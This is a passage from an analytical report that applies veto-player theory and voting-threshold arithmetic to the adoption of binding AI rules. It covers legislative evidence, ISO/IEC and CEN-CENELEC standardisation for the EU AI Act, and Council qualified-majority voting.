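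This argument relies on members not knowing which way the rule will drift. If everyone expects better training methods to reduce the rule's effect to 40, the member at 40 can get what she wants by waiting. Her loss is then 100 without delegation and 200 with a regulator who aims at 50, so she votes no and the proposal fails. The supporters could still win her vote by accepting a more lenient regulator, such as one who aims at 46. They would do better to delegate early, before the direction of the drift is obvious.

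The law can also limit how far the regulator may move the rule. Callander and Krehbiel expect the middle member to propose such limits to bring results closer to the policy she prefers, even though the limits leave everyone with less protection against drift. The EU has delegated one decision of this kind by letting the European Commission amend the AI Act's computing threshold.

A common objection is that delegation moves the dispute to who controls the regulator. Callander and Krehbiel acknowledge that they leave out the president's power to appoint agency heads. In the example above, suppose next year's appointment is equally likely to produce a regulator who aims at 40 or one who aims at 60. Delegation then doesn't help the members, because they face the same uncertainty as they did without a regulator.

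The protection that makes delegation work also makes a bad appointment hard to correct. If a new head of the regulator aims at 42, four council members will want a stricter regulator. They need a fifth vote to change the law, but the member at 40 is happy with the appointment. An assessor should therefore find out who appoints the head, how long the term lasts and who can dismiss the head early.

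## Checking the method against evidence from legislatures

The seven council members are hypothetical, so they vote as the model predicts. To test the model against real legislatures, political scientists place the parties in a government on a left–right scale and check whether governments pass fewer important laws when those parties are further apart.

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) counted significant laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Trivial laws would have distorted the count, so he identified the significant ones using the International Labour Organization's database of national labour laws and an international encyclopedia of labour law. He found 75, an average of five per country.

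Governments whose parties were further apart did pass fewer of these laws. Ganghof puts the difference between the most divided government and a single-party government at about one law, which is a lot when the average country passed one every two years. But the effect is no longer statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four were in office for a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws.

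### A test with 5,600 reforms

For *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017), Angelova, Bäck and colleagues went through more than 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. They recorded about 5,600 reforms of welfare, employment, tax and economic policy in 13 countries over about 20 years, starting in the mid-1980s. They counted only specific reforms, such as a five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit, and excluded vague reports that a government was fighting unemployment.

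The researchers worked out each party's position from its election manifestos. They compared different years within the same country so that lasting national features, such as a powerful president, would not distort the results.

The distance between the parties had no clear effect when every party in the cabinet was counted as a veto player, as Tsebelis recommends. It mattered only in *minimal winning cabinets*, which contain no more parties than they need for a majority in parliament. The average government made 17.7 reforms a year, and the table shows how that number changed with circumstances.

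| Circumstance | Change in reforms per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | +3.4 | 1.1 to 5.7 |
| Government one point further from its predecessors | +1.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| Parties one point further apart, minimal winning cabinet | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| Parties one point further apart, any other cabinet | +0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 |

A typical cabinet spanned about one point on this left–right scale, and the most divided ones spanned more than three. Among minimal winning cabinets, very divided ones adopted 5.6 fewer reforms a year than very united ones, a difference equal to about 32% of the average.

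The definition of a veto player explains why the type of cabinet matters. Some cabinets include a party they don't need for a majority, and the others can outvote it, so it has no veto. A minority government needs opposition votes, so some of its veto players are outside the cabinet and the researchers don't count them. Tsebelis had found the same pattern in his study of 75 laws, with a significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets. That makes it less likely that the pattern Angelova and colleagues found was due to chance.

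Even so, the distance between parties explains little of why some years produce more reforms than others. A model with economic conditions, changes of government and lasting national differences accounted for about 30% of the variation. Adding distance, and letting its effect depend on the type of cabinet, raised this to 31%.

Becher (2010), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, tested a different prediction, that who makes the proposals matters less when fewer can pass. He studied unemployment insurance and employment protection in 20 rich countries from 1973 to 2000. A minister's party affected the reforms only when the veto players had fairly similar policy positions, and its influence declined as those positions diverged.

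### Counting veto players without placing them

Bauer, Häge and Schneider (2004), in *Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform*, objected to counting laws at all, because one country may transform an industry with a single act while another passes ten small ones, and a count makes the second look more active. Instead, they measured how far 21 countries opened their telephone industries between 1980 and 2000. They scored each country on turning its telephone administration into a company, selling that company, and allowing competition in long-distance and international calls.

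The researchers first tried Tsebelis's index, which mostly counts the parties in government. It predicted neither how soon a country would take its next step nor how large the step would be. They got better results by separating coalition parties, which share responsibility for what the government does, from institutions that can block one another. They measured the role of these institutions by how federal a country was and how strong its second chamber was. Countries that scored one point higher on this measure took new steps at about a one-third lower rate.

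Coalition partners want their government to survive and can share the credit for its reforms, so they have more reason to help than an opposition party that controls a second chamber. An analyst who treats these two kinds of veto player alike will therefore overestimate some obstacles and underestimate others.

This was a test of the number of veto players, while Tsebelis's theory says that on a single scale only the distance between the outermost ones matters. That is a fair defense of his theory, but it doesn't help an assessor who has a list of vetoes and doesn't know what the people holding them want.

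Bauer and colleagues also point out that a large winset allows a big change but doesn't cause one. A government with few veto players may transform an industry or leave it alone. Having few veto players is therefore weak evidence that a constraint will pass, whereas having several who are far apart is better evidence that it won't.

By 2000 nearly all the countries had open markets, so a country's starting point in 1980 explained 96% of the variation in how far it moved. The vetoes seem to have affected the timing more than the final result. For an AI constraint, though, a delay of several years could be as bad as a defeat if companies release dangerous systems in the meantime.

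### Who has a veto, and what do they want?

Ganghof's complaint about the British pension study, that analysts have too much freedom in choosing veto players, also applies to statistical research. The indices he reviewed included from two to ten types of veto player and ranked countries quite differently, so at least one of them was likely to correlate with whatever a researcher wanted to explain. One well-known index of obstacles to welfare spending gave double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers. This raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported its creators' argument. Ganghof finds no clear theoretical reason for the double weighting.

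Measuring preferences is harder still. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' ratings of parties on a general left–right scale, which may not show what a party thinks about working hours, let alone about testing AI models. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory. If so, the test's success is weak evidence for the theory.

Preferences can also change during the period under study. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, other countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand under left-wing governments. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with one veto player made larger cuts than countries with several, as the theory predicts. But Ganghof argues that even left-wing parties wanted to cut taxes for the rich because finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve.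 Positions recorded before a shock of this kind therefore predict later votes poorly. Tsebelis had also overlooked a veto player in Australia, the Senate, which can reject tax bills.

Courts are also easy to misclassify. Tsebelis expects judges to agree with the parties that appoint them, so he usually does not count courts as veto players. In Germany, judges and parties both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties preferred unequal taxes because they also had to consider budgets and elections. The Constitutional Court did not have to consider either, and it became a crucial veto player.

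Tsebelis defends his simple counting rule by arguing that a coalition that outvotes one of its own parties risks breaking up, so even a party whose votes it doesn't need has some power. He adds that minority governments tend to be in the political centre, where they can look for support on either side. The results of Angelova and colleagues count against treating all cabinets alike, but they don't show that the whole approach fails. Angelova and colleagues mention that Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini got a much better fit for minority governments by also counting the opposition parties that supported them.

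Ganghof suggests another improvement, which he developed with Thomas Bräuninger. In the basic model, a party accepts any proposal that is even slightly better than the status quo. An opposition party may want more than that, because voters tend to give the government the credit. Ganghof therefore uses a *sacrifice ratio*:

largest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept ÷ distance between its ideal point and the status quo

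The basic model sets this ratio at 1. Suppose the council needs five votes, no rule is in force, and the pivotal member at 40 has a ratio of 0.6. She accepts only rules within 24 points of her ideal, so the strictest constraint that can pass falls from just under 80 to 64. She also rejects anything below 16, although a weak rule would be closer to what she wants than no rule. A small coalition party keen to stay in government may have a ratio above 1. With a ratio of 1.2, the member at 40 would accept a constraint of 88.

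The ratio helps explain why a party might vote against an AI bill that its own experts prefer to the current law. An assessor should record the ratio and the members' ideal points before the vote.

### Laws that protect people

Many of the laws in these studies were about taxes or markets, and the results could differ for protective rules. The costs of protective rules often fall on a few companies, which have good reason to look for a veto point where they can block the rules, as doctors did in Immergut's study of health insurance.

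The evidence from labour protection is mixed. Tsebelis's own data on working conditions supported his theory. But Angelova and colleagues also cite Bernhard Boockmann's study of whether 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 International Labour Organization conventions, which commit governments to labour standards. He found no support for the theory's predictions.

Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* follows bills on social benefits through the parliaments of Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Bills from governing parties' members or groups in parliament took longer when the coalition had more parties or the parties were further apart. An opposition-controlled second chamber also delayed them, but only if the law required its approval.

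None of this delayed bills from the cabinet. About 96% of them passed, compared with 25% of the bills from government parties in parliament. Cabinets discuss and change their bills before introducing them, so opponents may have won concessions or stopped a proposal before parliament saw it. Someone who looked only at votes in parliament would conclude that coalition partners had no effect. An AI bill could likewise pass easily after ministers removed its testing requirement, so an assessor should compare the final text with earlier drafts.

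The direction of a bill also mattered. When a coalition's most left-wing party was further to the right, government-party bills that expanded benefits, or mixed expansion with cuts, took longer to pass, but bills in areas where governments were under pressure to cut benefits did not pass any faster. A veto player's position can therefore delay new protections without making it easier to remove existing ones.

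Environmental rules would be a closer comparison for AI constraints. But Heichel and Schulze point out that a proper test must identify the significant changes, the veto players and their preferences, and that researchers have rarely done this for domestic environmental policy. The studies of labour and welfare law are therefore an imperfect substitute, and they don't establish whether vetoes hinder protective rules more than other laws.

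### When more vetoes help reform

In *Winners Take All*, Hellman drew attention to those who profited early from half-finished market reforms after the fall of communism. These early winners often tried to block further reforms that would have removed their special advantages. Many economists had expected the losers from reform to be the main obstacle.

Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) argue in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* that additional veto players can weaken interest groups that prefer partial reform. Suppose a government plans to require outside testing of AI models, and one company would pay up to 10 points for an exemption. Each veto player wants the full rule but would accept the exemption for 4 points. The company would pay 8 points to win over two veto players, but three would cost 12, which is more than it is willing to pay, so the full rule passes.

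Adding a veto player makes it more expensive for the company to buy an exemption, because every veto player must consent to one. But it also gives the company another person to ask for a refusal, and a single refusal stops the rule altogether. More vetoes are most likely to help when everyone who holds one thinks the current situation is unacceptable.

Gehlbach and Malesky found support for their argument in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2007), an earlier draft, gives detailed estimates for 24 countries but a different explanation, based on who makes the proposals. If the member at 40 can decide alone and there is no rule, the result is 40. If the member at 65 gains both a veto and the right to propose, the result is 65, because the member at 40 prefers that to no rule. Once 65 is in force, the member at 40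 can't loosen it alone, so the additional veto player has made the constraint both stricter and harder to remove.

The draft uses a reform index that runs from 0 for an unreformed socialist economy to 100 for a completed transition. The average country's score changed by 3.8 points a year. In countries that had hardly begun to reform, a typical increase in the measure of veto players went with about 2 more points of change. The effect fell to zero roughly halfway along the index and then became negative.

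The turning point varied by type of reform. It was about 72 for opening up trade and 83 for selling small state businesses, but only 40 for restructuring large enterprises and 44 for banking reform. Gehlbach and Malesky explain that nearly everyone agreed on the easy reforms, while people who stood to lose from new market institutions, including financial regulation, fought them. Binding AI rules may be more like the harder reforms.

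These estimates control for wealth, democracy, natural resources and distance from Western Europe. Countries that dispersed power may still have differed in other ways that made reform easier, so the estimates don't prove that the veto players caused the reforms.

Evidence from elsewhere also contradicts the idea that more vetoes always mean less change. According to *Divided we reform?*, US states between 1978 and 2010 were about 25% more likely to adopt a welfare reform when the two parties shared control of the state government than when one party controlled all of it. Case studies suggested that the governor, senate and house competed to propose reforms. After allowing for income, region and legal tradition, Tommasi and colleagues found no sign that countries with more veto players were worse at adapting their policies.

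### Testing a threshold by itself

All of these studies compare veto players rather than voting thresholds. Some US states require a legislative supermajority to raise taxes, while others require only a simple majority. Comparing these states' taxes may not isolate the effect of the threshold, because states choose their own rules and the reasons for their choice may also affect their taxes.

Suppose one state would collect 5% of its residents' income with or without a two-thirds rule, because its voters dislike taxes, and another would collect 8%. If only the low-tax state adopts the rule, comparing the two states would suggest that the rule cut taxes by three percentage points, when it had no effect. If voters instead adopt the rule because their legislature keeps raising taxes, the states with the rule will have high taxes, and the comparison can err in the other direction.

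Comparing each state with itself before and after it adopts the rule controls for lasting differences between states. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because voters may adopt the rule just as they are turning against taxes. Ideally, a researcher would study states that adopted it for reasons unrelated to taxes, but those are hard to find.

The same problem arises with AI constraints. A legislature that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal a testing rule probably had many members who supported the rule to begin with. If the rule is still in force ten years later, the threshold may have prevented its repeal, or a majority may never have wanted to repeal it. To tell which, an assessor can look for a repeal attempt that won a majority but fell short of two-thirds.

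### Applying the results to other bodies

For a national legislature, the results justify a moderate adjustment, but only after the assessor has checked that the parties need one another's votes. If an AI bill would have a 30% chance of passing under a united minimal winning coalition, the 32% drop in reforms suggests a chance of about 20% under a very divided one. This is only a rough guide, because many of the 5,600 reforms were much less controversial than a binding AI constraint would be.

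The percentage doesn't apply to a company board with seven directors. Angelova and colleagues averaged over 291 years of government, in which parties passed thousands of measures and mostly voted as blocs. A board may vote on a particular constraint only once. Its directors publish no manifestos, and replacing one of them can change the pivotal member. The assessor can still count votes, but needs to know what each director wants.

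Technical committees resemble the legislatures in these studies even less. Their members don't compete for voters, so they have less reason to reject a good proposal just to deny someone else the credit. Their employers may still have commercial reasons to object. Members may also have no fixed position until the committee has discussed the test results, and a redraft may satisfy an objector whose position on a left–right scale would have predicted a certain "no".

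## Judging a standards body that works by consensus

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or manage something. Standards are voluntary by default, so one becomes a safety constraint only when a law, a regulator or a contract attaches consequences to it.

The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, checks the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this *harmonised standard* is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.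 A company can prove compliance another way, but that is usually harder and more expensive.

The Commission is therefore a veto player, even though its officials attend the committee's meetings only as non-voting observers. It has already rejected an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, explains the underlying problem, which is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. The brief also notes that the Commission's request leaves out the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, so these standards will not directly regulate the training of the largest models.

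### From a working group to a published standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a procedure for writing international standards. Their members are national standards bodies, and those that undertake to work actively in a given committee are its *P-members*. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a standard normally goes through five steps:

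1. Somebody, usually a national body, proposes a new standard. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve, and at least four or five of them must also nominate experts to do the work.
2. A working group of these experts writes a draft by consensus. Experts whom P-members appoint take part in a personal capacity and do not represent their country.
3. The parent committee sends the draft to the national bodies for comment and tries to reach consensus on the technical content. If the secretariat wants to move on and two P-members disagree, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting.
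4. All national bodies can vote on the resulting *enquiry draft*.
5. They vote yes or no on a final text, and ISO or IEC publishes it.

A project that has not reached the fifth step after 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless it gets a single extension of up to 12 months. Opponents of a strict standard can therefore defeat it without winning a vote, by prolonging the committee's discussions until the deadline passes.

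For ISO and IEC, as in the Electropedia definition, only sustained opposition from an important interest prevents consensus. *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, guidance from the European standards body CEN, adds that the committee must try to take everyone's views into account and "reconcile any conflicting arguments". A committee may therefore reach consensus despite overruling an objection, but only if it has considered the objection carefully.

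The person who judges whether opposition is sustained and important, usually the chair, can greatly affect the result. In the seven-member council with no rule in force, unanimity limited constraints to just under 20 because the member at 10 could refuse anything stricter. If the chair decides that this member is not an important part of the interests concerned, the member at 25 becomes pivotal and the limit rises to just under 50. In doubtful cases, the ISO/IEC rules have long allowed a two-thirds vote of the P-members to substitute for consensus at the third step. In the council, that would require five votes and raise the limit to just under 80.

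### Two votes on one file format

According to ISO, the enquiry draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the committee's P-members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second requirement also counts votes from countries that had no part in writing the draft. ISO does not count abstentions.

Both tests mattered in the dispute over Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft Office. Opponents argued that an international standard for office documents already existed and that OOXML was too closely tied to one company's products. The draft failed in September 2007. National bodies could change their votes after a meeting in Geneva the following February to deal with the comments, and the draft then passed.

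| Test | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | No more than a quarter |

In 2007 the draft fell five votes short of the 22 it needed from P-members, but it missed the second test by only one vote. If one of the 18 opponents had abstained, exactly a quarter of the votes would have been negative, which that test allows.

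Nine P-members abstained in 2008. If their abstentions had counted in the total, support would have been 24 of 41, or 59%, and OOXML would have failed again. Several countries had also become P-members in the months before the first vote, so an assessor who counts likely votes on an AI standard should check the membership list again shortly before the ballot.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the result, and ISO and IEC rejected the appeals. A country that votes against an international standard can therefore delay it and demand answers to its comments, but can't veto it.

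### The European vote

The standards for the AI Act come from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies from 34 countries. Under the CEN-CENELEC rules (2026), members must make every effort to reach unanimity, but they approve a European standard by weighted vote.

A CEN draft needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries voting yes must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes and 71% of the weighted votes. Suppose 14 countries with 250 million people vote yes on a CEN draft, and six with 150 million vote no. The draft has 70% of the votes but fails because the yes countries have only 62.5% of the population. If one of the six opponents, a country of 50 million, abstains instead, the draft passes because the yes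 countries now have 71% of the population of the countries voting.

An abstention in this CEN vote helps a proposal, but under the qualified majority rule in the EU's Council it counts against one. A government that tells both its ministers and its standards body to abstain will therefore hurt a proposal in the Council and help one at CEN.

CEN and CENELEC also have members from outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If an ordinary draft fails, they count the EEA members' votes separately, and the draft passes if it meets both tests among those members. Countries outside the EEA therefore can't block it by themselves. For standards the Commission has requested, they always count both the full vote and the EEA vote. CEN's *Voting policy* applies this double count to the vote on starting the work as well as to the later ballots.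 Since July 2023, EU law has reserved certain decisions on these standards to the EEA members (CEN-CENELEC, 2023), so an assessor should calculate their vote first.

### The committee writing standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. The Commission first formally requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat. The deadline passed without a standard. That spring, CEN and CENELEC said that work due by August 2025 would continue into 2026, as Kroet reports in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026.

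In October 2025 the technical boards that supervise the work of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes both. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see for information and final comments. The second measure changed the voting procedure. A European standard normally goes through an *Enquiry*, in which the public can comment and national bodies vote, and then a *Formal Vote* on the final text. The boards decided to skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry result was positive, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

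The first measure moved the drafting away from people who could hold it up, and the second removed a veto point, but neither changed the voting threshold. Normally a national body can vote yes at the Enquiry in the hope of improvements, then reject the final text if the improvements aren't made. Without a Formal Vote, a national body with serious doubts has to vote no at the Enquiry or trust the committee to fix the problem later.

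Several people leading work on the standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual process (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*). The two bodies replied that the departure was "exceptional" (MLex, *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say*, 2025). CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary of the dispute, lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the subjects of the accelerated drafts. It reports that critics expected serious harm to standardisation, while supporters thought the plan balanced urgency with openness because it kept the public Enquiry.

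The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs to control and document how it develops and maintains a system. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and had published it by the end of July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), 15 months after the original deadline. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, says it took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the Official Journal reference five days later.

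It is unclear whether EN 18286 used the shortcut of skipping the formal approval vote, because iTeh's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that such a vote closed on 11 June 2026. The standard's success is therefore weak evidence of whether the shortcut works.

Other important standards were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the cybersecurity draft went to Enquiry only in May 2026. iTeh's *prEN 18282* gives the cybersecurity standard's planned publication date as January 2027, later than the boards' target.

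### How much of the delay came from consensus?

A lower voting threshold would have produced the standards sooner if the consensus rule caused the delay. It would have made little difference if the cause was a shortage of qualified people to write the standards, because members would still have had no text to vote on.

There is evidence for both explanations. The JRC reported in 2024 that committees had often struggled to agree on which new standards to start and what each should cover, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes" and caused delays. This is the best evidence against the consensus rule, because members could have settled these decisions by voting. The secretariat also lists consensus-building among the difficulties, along with the technical complexity of the work and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

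At the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission's representatives linked the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with other participants. The newsletter's descriptions of the drafts show that they were late for different reasons. The datasets draft needed more contributions, which is a labour problem. The editors of the risk management draft were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, which looks more like a result of requiring consensus, although some of those requests may have corrected real mistakes. The cybersecurity team was rewriting its draft because the Commission had found that it fell short of what the Act needs, a problem that a lower threshold for agreement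 within the committee would not have solved.

The standards body also had little existing work to copy, because the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice, as Adam Leon Smith points out in an online article on the delay. He adds that other EU standards have been late too, including one for cement whose revision has taken more than a decade.

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe separated delay caused by commercial conflict from delay caused by growing workload or complexity. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose working groups set technical standards for the internet by "rough consensus". Its standards took much longer to produce in 2003 than in 1993, as the internet became a business. Simcoe measured commercial conflict by the share of each group's email discussion that came from company addresses. The groups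 also published documents that were not standards, which companies had less reason to fight over. Groups with a larger company share tended to take longer to produce standards, but not these other documents. If workload or complexity had been the whole explanation, both kinds of document should have slowed down.

The comparison is persuasive for internet standards, but its results may not carry over to JTC 21. Companies writing internet standards often compete to have their own technology chosen, because the winner gains a head start or income from patents. In a dispute over an AI safety standard, many companies may share an interest in lower testing costs. Researchers could still use the same method, because CEN and CENELEC approve technical reports, which contain no binding requirements, by simple majority. If JTC 21's technical reports were as late as its standards, workload would be the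 more likely cause of the delays.

From the evidence so far, consensus probably slowed the choice of projects and the risk management standard, while shortages of experts and the Commission's quality checks held up other standards. Majority voting would therefore probably not remove the whole delay.

### When waiting is worth it

Delay can help a standards body choose the better proposal. Joseph Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012) models consensus as a *war of attrition*, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Each of two sides supports its own proposal, and only that side knows how good the proposal is. A side with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The better proposal therefore tends to win, but everyone goes without a standard in the meantime.

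Suppose two groups in a committee each have a draft standard for testing AI models. One draft is worth 100 points to the public and the other 80, but outsiders can't tell which is which. Each month without a standard subtracts 2 points. Choosing a draft at random gives an expected 90 points immediately. If consensus always finds the better draft, it gives 100 points minus 2 for each month it takes, so it is better only if it takes less than five months. If the worse draft is worth only 40 points, a random choice gives an expected 70, and consensus is better if it takes less than 15 months.

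A lower threshold is therefore most useful when the proposals are of similar quality, delay does a lot of harm, and each side has a large private stake in its own draft. Voters who know something about the drafts should also do better than a random choice. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral person with the power to end a deadlock can improve on both methods, even if that person can't judge the proposals. The sponsor of a poor draft may give up early, and the neutral person limits the wait if neither side does.

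The October 2025 decision only partly followed this idea. The technical boards intervened from outside the dispute, but they gave the drafting to experts who were already active in the committee and may have had positions to defend. The model also assumes the sides can't compromise on substance or pay each other to give way. Safety standards leave more room for compromise, for example on how often a company must repeat a test.

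### Who takes part, and what they can hide

Only national standards bodies vote in CEN's ballots, so anyone who wants to influence a vote has to go through one. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses have their own EU-funded European organisations in the committee, but these have no vote, even though the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting. People from SaferAI, a non-profit, attended as part of their national delegations, which also gave them a way to influence how their countries voted.

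Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission, citing a questionnaire, replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. Large companies could still dominate, because the people who answered may differ from those who did not, and a company that pays someone to work on a standard full-time can have more influence than several volunteers.

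Outsiders can't easily check who employs the committee's experts. Its online platform shows only which national body appointed each one, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission about the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The inquiry ended in November with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026), but the Ombudsman asked the Commission to secure more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

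This secrecy is a serious problem for the calculation because an assessor can find out the threshold but not the members' ideal points, or even which interests are represented. The best substitutes for this information are comments that organisations publish themselves and changes between successive public drafts.

### Weaker or only slower?

Consensus lets companies weaken a standard as well as delay it. A committee that can't agree on a test may settle for requiring companies to take "appropriate" measures, which every member can accept because each can interpret the word differently. JRC warns against requirements that are too abstract or open, and notes that companies can't gain a presumption of compliance by following a document that contains only recommendations.

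The Commission's check limits how far consensus can weaken a standard. Suppose the council's chair can overrule only one objector, so the strictest standard that can pass is just under 50. If the Commission would accept a standard of 40, the committee can agree on a standard from 40 to just under 50. If the Commission insists on 60, the committee can't produce an acceptable standard, and the need for consensus causes delay. At ISO and IEC, where no regulator has to approve the text, it is more likely to weaken the requirements.

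The history of ISO/IEC 42001 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. International members finished that standard in 2023, years before JTC 21 finished its own, and the Commission then found the international standard unsuitable for the Act. But the standard's writers were trying to help organisations manage AI, so they may never have wanted the stricter rules that the Act requires.

The Commission also tries to influence drafts before it receives them. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge found that its officials had been exceptionally involved in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The two researchers warn that using such powers could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. If national bodies see the committee as an arm of the Commission, they may be less willing to provide the experts it needs.

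Working faster can also weaken a standard. The working group on risk management set aside earlier contributions for a catalogue of AI risks to finish the main document sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. A faster procedure might therefore have produced a less complete standard sooner.

Companies' willingness to compromise also depends on what happens without a standard. If the Act's duties apply anyway, a company has to prove compliance without clear instructions, which it may find worse than a fairly strict standard. If the member at 10 finds this as bad as a constraint of 60, it will accept any standard below 60, whereas its limit was 20 when the alternative was no rule. Postponing the duties because standards are missing, as the EU did in 2026, removes this pressure to compromise.

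The Commission can also apply pressure by threatening to write its own *common specifications*, which the AI Act allows if the standards are late or inadequate. It said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so yet, but would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment. In October it proposed clarifying this power for EU standards generally and setting clearer deadlines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal is part of a plan, described in the same article, to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The threat can change a vote only if members believe the Commission has the staff and the will to write the specifications.

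### Adopting a strict requirement and removing one

To get a strict testing requirement into a harmonised standard, its supporters need enough votes to start the project and enough experts to write the requirement. They then need a text that no important interest keeps opposing, or a chair willing to call a vote. The draft must pass the weighted vote, and the Commission must accept it. Large companies have the most influence during drafting, when they can supply experts and object repeatedly. To block the draft at the ballot, they have to persuade more than 45% of the countries voting, or countries with more than 35% of the population of all countries voting, to vote no.

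From the start of a European project, a *standstill* bars national bodies from publishing a new standard on the same subject that could conflict with it, unless the technical board makes an exception. Delay at the European level can therefore stop a country from adopting stricter tests as a national standard, even if it would have acted alone. For an urgent health or safety problem, a national body can propose an amendment to an existing European standard, and CEN and CENELEC must complete the procedure within four months.

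Once the requirement is in force, the same weighted vote protects it. A simple majority can open a revision that leaves the standard's scope unchanged, but the revised text must meet the 55% and 65% thresholds again. If it falls short, the old text remains. Even if opponents pass a looser version, companies cannot rely on it under the Act until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

The European Parliament or a member state can formally object that a harmonised standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference. This procedure helps people who think a standard is too weak. A company that thinks a standard is too strict gains little from a withdrawal, because it still has the duties in the Act and loses the easiest way to show that it meets them. To escape those duties, it has to persuade legislators to change the Act.

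## Judging the EU: qualified majority in the Council and the other vetoes

Changing the AI Act requires three bodies to agree. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose the change. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where each of the 27 national governments has a seat, must then approve the same text.

### Counting states and people

The Council of the European Union adopts about 80% of EU laws by qualified majority. A law then needs the votes of at least 55% of the 27 governments, which means 15, and their countries must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Fewer than four governments cannot block a law, even if their countries have more than 35% of the population.

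The population figures change every year. For 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives Germany 18.47% of the total, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%. Together they have 46.84%, which leaves the other 24 countries with 53.16%, less than the required 65%. Without the four-state rule, these three could block any law. With it, they need a fourth government. Any other government would be enough, even that of Malta, with 0.13% of the population.

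| Governments that vote no or abstain | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.84% | Passes, because there are only three |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 46.97% | Fails |
| France, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria | 34.42% | Passes, because the others have 65.58% |
| The 13 smallest countries | 9.57% | Fails, because only 14 governments are in favour |

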